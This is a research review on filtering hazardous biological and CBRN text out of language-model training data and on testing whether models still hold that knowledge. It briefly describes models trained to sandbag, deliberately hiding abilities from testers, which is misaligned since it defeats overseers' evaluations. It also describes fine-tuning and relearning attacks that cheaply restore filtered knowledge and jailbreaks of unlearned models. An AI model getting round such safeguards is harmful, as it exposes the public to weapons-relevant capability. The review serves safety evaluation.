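Models trained without viral proteins kept nearly all of the benefit of scale on other proteins but only about 36% of it on viral ones (95% interval, 13% to 60%). Narrower filters mostly affected the protein families they removed. A filter that removed 0.11% of the entries impaired the prediction of viral sequences about 60% as much as the one that removed 4.8%.

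Durability was much worse. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, and even for the largest model this took less than $80 of computing. Smaller models needed less computation, with a 650-million-parameter model requiring less than a third as much. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker would not face the shortage of text that the *Deep Ignorance* researchers relied on. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

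The study used one training run per model and one architecture, and its tests measure prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

### Whether the knowledge always leaks

The experiments suggest that filtering can work despite routes such as paraphrase, translation and inference. In *Deep Ignorance*, an imperfect filter reduced one measure of knowledge to the level of guessing, and 300 million tokens of further training did not quickly restore it. In the protein models, knowledge of the remaining families did little to make up for the families that the researchers had removed. For specialized subjects, most of the ways a fact can reach a model seem to involve text that a topic filter can recognize.

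Chen and colleagues used a classifier to filter text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a "medium" size Anthropic model. Accuracy on WMDP questions, where guessing would score 25%, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. The small effect is not surprising, because the researchers had chosen a threshold that caused no significant drop in harmless abilities, and the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. But anyone who heard only that the developer had filtered the topic would probably expect a larger effect.

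The above-chance accuracy that remains after filtering could come from text the filter missed, from inference based on the general biology the model was allowed to learn, or from clues in the questions. Such clues are a bigger problem in multiple-choice tests and would help explain why the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* beat chance on only one of the two tests. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

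The protein experiments come closer to isolating inference, because the filter relied on database labels and should have missed very little. Larger filtered models were still somewhat better on viral proteins, presumably because they generalized from other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Permitted data can therefore make up for part of what a filter removes, though it did not make up for all of it in this case.

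The main uncertainty is whether these results hold for larger models. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models in both studies that measured this, which is encouraging, but the largest model with a stated size in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers had also stopped training early. Their unfiltered model answered 53% of the full WMDP-Bio set correctly, compared with 61% to 72% for other open models of similar size. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that a filter misses. Current models are also far better at combining facts than the ones in these experiments, so they could infer more of the removed knowledge from permitted text.

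### Ten restatements out of 200

How much the missed samples matter depends on how often the data repeats a fact. A filter's recall is the share of relevant texts that it catches. If the data contains $n$ restatements of a fact and the filter has recall $r$, the expected number left is

$$n(1-r).$$

A filter with 95% recall misses ten of 200 restatements on average. If it catches or misses each one independently, the chance that it removes all 200 is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,500. It would need a recall of 99.65% to have an even chance of removing them all. If a detail appears only three times, the 95% filter has an 86% chance of removing every mention.

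Filtering should therefore work better on rare details than on well-known facts. This is useful if the details that make a subject dangerous are also the ones that few people write about. Small improvements to a good filter also matter a lot. If 200 texts contain a fact, raising recall from 95% to 99% removes only eight more of them, but it cuts the number left from ten to two. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern when they deliberately added errors to their classifier's labels. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective.

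Whether ten restatements are enough for a model to learn the fact depends on the size of the corpus. Chang and colleagues put the forgetting threshold at roughly 90 billion tokens. By that threshold, a model could learn the fact from ten restatements spread evenly over 500 billion tokens, which puts them 50 billion tokens apart, but probably not from ten spread over a trillion, which puts them 100 billion apart.

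In practice, the misses are correlated. A filter that fails on one German post will probably fail on the next, and a term list that misses one explanation in everyday words will miss others like it. The errors may also have a common source. In *Deep Ignorance*, the same language model wrote the term list and labelled part of the classifier's training data, so a kind of text the model failed to recognize could get past both stages.

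When a filter's misses are correlated, its average recall doesn't show how many restatements of each fact remain. Suppose there are 20 facts about glazes, each with 200 restatements. If misses are independent, a recall of 95% leaves about ten restatements of every fact. But a filter could also reach 95% by removing every restatement of 19 facts and none of the twentieth, perhaps because potters discuss that one only in German. Someone who needed all 20 facts would be worse off in the second case, but someone who needed only the twentieth would get a model that had learned it as well as it would have without the filter.

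For the same reason, adding another filter helps less than it would if the filters' misses were independent. If two filters each catch 95% of 200 restatements and a developer deletes whatever either one flags, independent misses would leave an average of half a restatement. If both filters miss the same ten, all ten remain and the second filter adds nothing. Chen and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they added a search for hazardous names to their classifier, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the texts with those names.

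A developer also can't easily measure recall on the training corpus itself. Hazardous texts are a tiny share of a corpus, so people would have to label an enormous sample to find the ones a filter missed. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers did not attempt this, and their 98% comes from a test set made mostly of scientific papers and rewrites of them. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on artificial documents. The top-ranked classifier, which scored 0.96 out of 1, did not help when they used it as a second check on real data. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

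### What developers state about their filters

Developers' public statements rarely give a filter's recall, its threshold or the share of data it removed. *Deep Ignorance* reviews 2025 reports from several leading companies that mentioned filtering harmful text. None gave precise details of what the company had filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged the result. A researcher quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) called the companies "incredibly secretive" about pre-training and attributed this to competition and copyright risks.

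The most specific recent statement about a released model is in OpenAI's model card for its open-weight model, *gpt-oss*. OpenAI states there that it reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The statement describes the filtered topic but doesn't identify any excluded document or specify how much the filtering reduced the model's knowledge.

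*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper on the same model, adds that the company roughly halved several biology datasets. Downsampling is much weaker than exclusion. If those datasets contained 200 restatements of a fact, about 100 would remain, which is plenty for a model to learn from. Downsampling could still matter for facts that appear only a few times.

Some statements from 2026 are less specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text "curated and filtered for quality and safety", without naming a hazardous subject. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods", such as removing duplicates. Either description could apply whether or not the company thoroughly filtered out hazardous biology.

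In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that any skill the model has in cybersecurity probably comes from its general capabilities, since the company did not optimize the model for it. This shows why a lack of targeted training is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, although Anthropic's statement is not about removing data.

Only Chen and colleagues report a filter's measured effect on ability, which they found by comparing models trained with and without it. The effect was modest, but their result is more informative than a general statement that a developer filtered a topic. However, the result comes from an experiment, and they do not state that Anthropic used the same filter for any model it released.

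## Testing for the knowledge itself

To check a model for knowledge of why the Tarn Blue bowls cracked, a tester has to question it. The main methods differ in the input the tester provides and in how they fail.

| Method | What the tester puts in | What the tester measures | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A question and its possible answers | How often the model picks the right one | The options can give the answer away |
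| Open or fill-in question | The question alone | A grade for the answer, or the probability of the correct one | The grader makes mistakes, or the model expects different wording |
| Expert-graded task | A realistic job for the model, or for a person using it | Whether the result meets an expert's standard | The result also depends on the user's skill |
| Further training | More text, then the same questions again | How far and how fast the score rises | The new text may teach the facts |
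| Counterfactual comparison | The same questions, to a model trained without the text or topic | The difference in scores | The two models may differ in other ways |

### Multiple-choice questions as a proxy

Researchers can't publish a test made of dangerous facts. Li, Pan and colleagues therefore built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, from questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous facts, resembles them or is a component of them (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). If firing Tarn Blue were dangerous, a proxy question might be how quickly a related glaze can cool. One version of their paper gives a total of 4,157 questions. The released set has 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

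The tester gives the model a question with four options and records the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They do not treat a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

To check the proxy, they tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy, but sampling error on 122 questions is about four percentage points. The two scores could also differ in a model whose developer had built a filter around the public questions.

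The wording of the options is a bigger problem. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%. Three models that were shown the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, compared with about 20 if they had been guessing independently. The study's unfiltered model scored 73% on those 405 questions and 43% on the rest, so its overall score of 53% overstated its knowledge. Dropping all 405 may overcorrect, though, since a model with real knowledge can sometimes recognize a true statement without the question.

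A score can even rise when the training text is false. The same researchers trained models on biology papers they had filled with errors, expecting this to suppress knowledge of the subject. Scores rose on several tests instead. The researchers suspect the text made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions.

### Questions without options

*Deep Ignorance* also used a fill-in test, which scores each answer separately without showing the model the options. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72% on the full set of WMDP biology questions with the options visible, but 46% on the 1,076 questions that work in the fill-in format. Some of this drop comes from losing the clues in the options. But the fill-in test can also underestimate knowledge, because a model that gives a high probability to "bring the heat down gently" may give a low probability to "cool it slowly", even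 though they mean the same thing.

An open question lets the model answer in its own words, and a person or another model grades the answer. This solves the problem of wording, but a grader may give credit for a fluent answer that leaves out the important detail.

In either format, a model could still answer with a good guess from general science. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the example of the year the World Health Organization was founded. Basic knowledge of history rules out a date a million years ago, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 1948 and 1949. A tester who wants to know whether a model learned a particular fact should therefore ask for arbitrary details, such as the exact cooling time in the potter's recipe. If the tester is concerned about misuse, a good guess matters as much as a remembered fact.

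### Wrong answers from a model that knows

If a tester marks each refusal as a wrong answer, a model that has the knowledge may score as if it lacked it. Reading the probabilities of the four answer letters avoids this, since a model assigns them whether or not it would refuse in a written response. Reading probabilities doesn't help against methods such as circuit breaking.

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge of this kind with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. They trained it on half of the questions, and it did only slightly better than chance on the other half. They took this as evidence that their unlearning method had done more than superficially hide the knowledge. But a failed probe is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because, as Deeb and Roger point out, probes also fail on models treated with RMU, which people can still jailbreak.

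A model may also underperform deliberately. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that testers could not reliably identify models trained to hide their abilities. Training these models on one correct example restored their full performance, but the same training sometimes improved honest models too.

### Training the model again

Further training usually brings hidden knowledge back quickly, but Deeb and Roger note that there is no reliable baseline for relearning time, so a tester can't tell whether 50 steps of training recovered an old fact or taught a new one.

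Their solution is to train on some facts and test on others. They call information fully removed if the weights $U(\theta)$ after unlearning carry no information about the correct answer $Y$:

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

If a fact has been removed from the weights, they would not be predictably different had the true answer been different. To test this, a tester could take 100 facts about glazes, unrelated to each other, that a developer had tried to remove, retrain the model on 80 of them and ask it about the other 20. Since nobody could work out the 20 from the 80, any it answered correctly must have been in the weights already.

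Deeb and Roger applied several unlearning methods, mainly to Llama 3 8B, then retrained the models on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested them on 157 others. For facts learned in pre-training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every method, so most of the knowledge had only been hidden. The test depends on the facts being independent, but some of the original WMDP questions draw on the same information, so Deeb and Roger made a version with less overlap.

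Relearning speed is some evidence that a model retains knowledge, but perhaps not much. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught a small model invented facts and then trained it on about 3,000 other facts until it had partly forgotten them. For comparison, Zhou used facts whose names and answers the model had seen but never together, facts for which it had learned a wrong answer, and facts it had never seen. The model relearned correctly learned facts faster, but saved only about 18% of the updates that a never-seen fact required. Learning a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, so familiarity with the question doesn't seem to explain the effect. If a new fact takes ten updates, an old one might take about eight, and a tester would probably miss the difference without matched facts for comparison.

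*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that the strongest predictor of which biomedical terms a model learned in fine-tuning was knowledge it already had but did not normally show.

The choice of training text can change the result. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten answers returned after fine-tuning on text with the same format about different entities, but not on text about the same entities in another format. In an earlier benchmark, the topic mattered most. Until researchers resolve this, a tester should try both kinds of text before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

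Training a model on documents about a subject can teach it that subject. *Deep Ignorance* attacked its filtered models by training them on papers, including some used to write the WMDP questions, so any improvement could have been new learning. Its attack with unrelated Wikipedia articles was a cleaner test for hidden knowledge.

### Comparison with a model that never had the text

A counterfactual model provides the missing baseline. The tester gives it and the tested model the same further training and compares the results. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for knowledge-graph embeddings, models that represent facts as links between entities. Suppose that retraining raises the tested model's score from 30% to 70% and the counterfactual model's from 30% to 65%. Most of the tested model's gain is then new learning, and at most a small part is recovered knowledge.

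The comparison can mislead if filtering removes something besides the facts. For instance, a model trained on fewer exam questions might do badly because it isn't used to the format. To check for this, *Deep Ignorance* gave its unfiltered model and one of its filtered models extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, with relevant biology removed. Both scores rose by about two points, to 45.6% for the unfiltered model and 35.8% for the filtered one. The gap barely changed, so the filtered model very probably scored low because it didn't know the subject.

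Even two models trained on the same data differ somewhat. Zhou had set a margin for treating two models as equivalent, and found that models with identical training histories but different random seeds differed by more than that. A small difference between one filtered model and one unfiltered model could therefore be noise. Training more models to check is expensive. The pre-training runs for *Deep Ignorance* used a computing contract worth $476,000, even though the models were much smaller than the leading ones.

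The best comparison also depends on the question. Comparing the tested model with one trained without the potter's page shows what that page contributed, which may be nothing if other pages contain the same fact. To find out whether the tested model has knowledge of slow cooling, the tester needs a counterfactual model trained without any page that contains the fact.

### From correct answers to practical ability

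Some models outperform experts on written biology tests, including tests on planning and troubleshooting experiments. An expert can grade a model's written plan, but the grade doesn't show whether a beginner could carry it out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model a dual-use procedure. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each person was in.

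Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. However, the group with the models did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in that group than in the internet group. In a later analysis of all five tasks, access to the models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

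The tests that models do well on usually have questions written by experts in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, and people who used the models more did not do better on the task where the researchers checked for this effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn handling skills better by watching somebody than by reading instructions.

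A high score on a knowledge test is therefore poor evidence that a model will make a beginner capable. But the trial doesn't show that such knowledge is harmless. It measured how much models helped beyond what the internet already provided, so a model could have all the relevant knowledge and still add little. It also didn't measure the effect on skilled users, and current models are considerably stronger than those in the trial. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which gave participants an unrealistic advantage.

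### Tests for an entity instead of a document

Some newer tests target something between a document and a piece of knowledge. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* describes earlier tests that check whether the training data included any text by a particular user or from a particular dataset, but these require samples of the text. The paper introduces entity-level membership inference, which aims to determine whether the training data included information about a person or organization, using only that entity's name and a list of related names.

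To test for knowledge of a person, the tester gives the model the person's name and 20 clues, such as places and colleagues, and asks who the person is. The tester then repeats the question with the clues reordered, partly removed, or otherwise changed. Software measures how similar the answers are, and a classifier trained on known cases uses that similarity to decide whether the person was in the training data. The method assumes that the answers will stay consistent if the model has knowledge of the person and vary if it doesn't.

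The highest AUCs were 0.97 for people and 0.89 for organizations. At a 1% false-positive rate, the version with the highest AUC for people identified only 27% of members, while another identified 73%.

These results depend on how the researchers built their non-members. They joined the first half of one real name to the second half of another and took each clue from a different Wikipedia article, while the clues for each real person came from a single article. A large model often replied that the mixed clues looked like a random assortment of names and dates, so the test may partly measure whether the clues belong together. A harder test would use invented people with plausible lives. If the clues about an invented potter were a pottery town, two glazes and a kiln maker, a model might consistently answer "a ceramic artist" even though the name never appeared in its training data. The method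 would count that consistency as evidence of membership because it doesn't check whether the answers are true.

The theory behind the method assumes that a model never produces correct facts about an entity that was absent from its training data. This is close to true for arbitrary details of a private person's life, but much less plausible for technical subjects, where a model can often infer the answer. The researchers acknowledge that real models guess, but expect the guesses to vary between prompts. However, a sound inference from general science would probably be as consistent across prompts as a memorized fact.

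Even if the assumption holds, a positive result does not identify a document. The researchers concede in their proof that "semantically indistinguishable" information in the training data would have the same effect as the original. They see this as an advantage because it avoids the problem of near-duplicates. It may well be one for a privacy complaint, since a person may care only that the model learned their address, but it doesn't help anyone check whether a developer excluded a particular page.

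### Reading a document test and a knowledge test together

Testers can learn more by running a membership test on the potter's page and also asking the model about its content, but every combination of results has several possible explanations.

| Membership test on the page | Knowledge test | Competing explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The model learned the fact from the page, or edited copies raised the score, or the fact came from elsewhere | Search the data for the page and its near-duplicates, and ask about a detail that only the page contains |
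| Positive | Negative | The model trained on the page without learning the fact, or similar text inflated the score, or the model is withholding the answer | Repeat the score with a reference trained on similar text, then ask in other formats and after further training on unrelated facts |
| Negative | Positive | Paraphrases, translations or fragments taught the fact, or the model made a sound guess, or it trained on the page too few times for the test to detect | Ask for arbitrary details, search the data by meaning, and compare with a model trained without the topic |
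| Negative | Negative | The model had neither the page nor the fact, or both tests missed, or it knows the fact only in another language | Check the data, ask in other languages, and compare relearning with a counterfactual model |

Several of these checks need the training data or a specially trained model, so an outsider often can't finish the investigation without the developer's help.

### How little a correct answer reveals about one page

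Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer trained on the potter's page. The model then correctly answers that Tarn Blue needs slow cooling. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability that the page was in the training data.

For simplicity, suppose each text that recommends slow cooling has an independent 30% chance of teaching the model the fact. A model that has learned it answers correctly 95% of the time, and one that hasn't guesses correctly 20% of the time. With $k$ such texts in the training data, the chance of a correct answer is

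$$P(\text{correct}\mid k)=0.20+0.75\,(1-0.7^k).$$

If the tester knows that ten forum posts with the advice were in the data, the chance of a correct answer is 92.9% without the page and 93.5% with it. The probability that the developer used the page becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.935}{0.5\times0.935+0.5\times0.929}\approx0.502.$$

The correct answer has raised the probability from 50% to only 50.2%.

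| Other texts with the advice | Correct without the page | Correct with the page | Probability that the page was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 42.5% | 68% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 77.0% | 53% |
| 10 | 92.9% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| 30 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 50.0% |

The numbers are invented, and the effects of real texts on what a model learns aren't independent. But whenever other texts are enough for a model to learn a fact, it will be about as likely to give the answer whether or not the page was in its training data.

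A detail found only on the page would be much better evidence. Suppose the potter mentions on the page that the glaze is named after a dog, and a model that hasn't learned this has a 1% chance of guessing it. With the other assumptions unchanged, a correct answer raises the probability that the model was trained on the page from 50% to 97%. If the training data also included a supplier's copy of the page, the probability would rise to only 63%.

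The slow-cooling answer is more useful for testing a claim about the whole topic. Suppose the tester thinks it equally likely that the developer removed the page and all ten posts or removed nothing. The model would answer correctly 20% of the time in the first case and 93.5% in the second, so a correct answer raises the probability that the developer removed nothing from 50% to 82%. A set of questions about different glazes could provide much stronger evidence.

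### The evidence for three claims

A developer who says "We excluded these documents" has to support that claim with evidence from the dataset. The developer needs to provide a list of the documents, a matching rule, and the results of a search through the final data for every stage of training. The search should also cover the original pages behind any text that a language model rewrote. If the list is too sensitive to publish, an outside auditor can repeat the search privately. The model's answers to questions are poor evidence of whether a document was included, unless the questions are about details unique to that document.

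To support the statement "we filtered this topic", a developer has to define the topic and report how much text the filter removed and how much relevant text it missed. The estimate of missed text should come from a sample that the filter did not select, with separate figures for different languages and writing styles. Comparing test scores from models trained with and without the filter would show how much the filter reduced knowledge of the topic.

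"This model lacks this knowledge" is the hardest claim to support, and a developer can't infer it from the other two. Testers should ask open questions in several languages, let the model reason at length, and use a version that doesn't refuse. They should then retrain it on independent facts and check whether it does better than a counterfactual model given the same training. The developer should also specify whether the claim covers the model alone or a product with a search tool.

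A stronger method might still extract the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* says that attacks like those it reports can establish only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. A developer can therefore justify a claim such as "with these methods and up to 300 million tokens of further training, testers found no more knowledge than in a model trained without the topic", but not a claim that no method could extract more.
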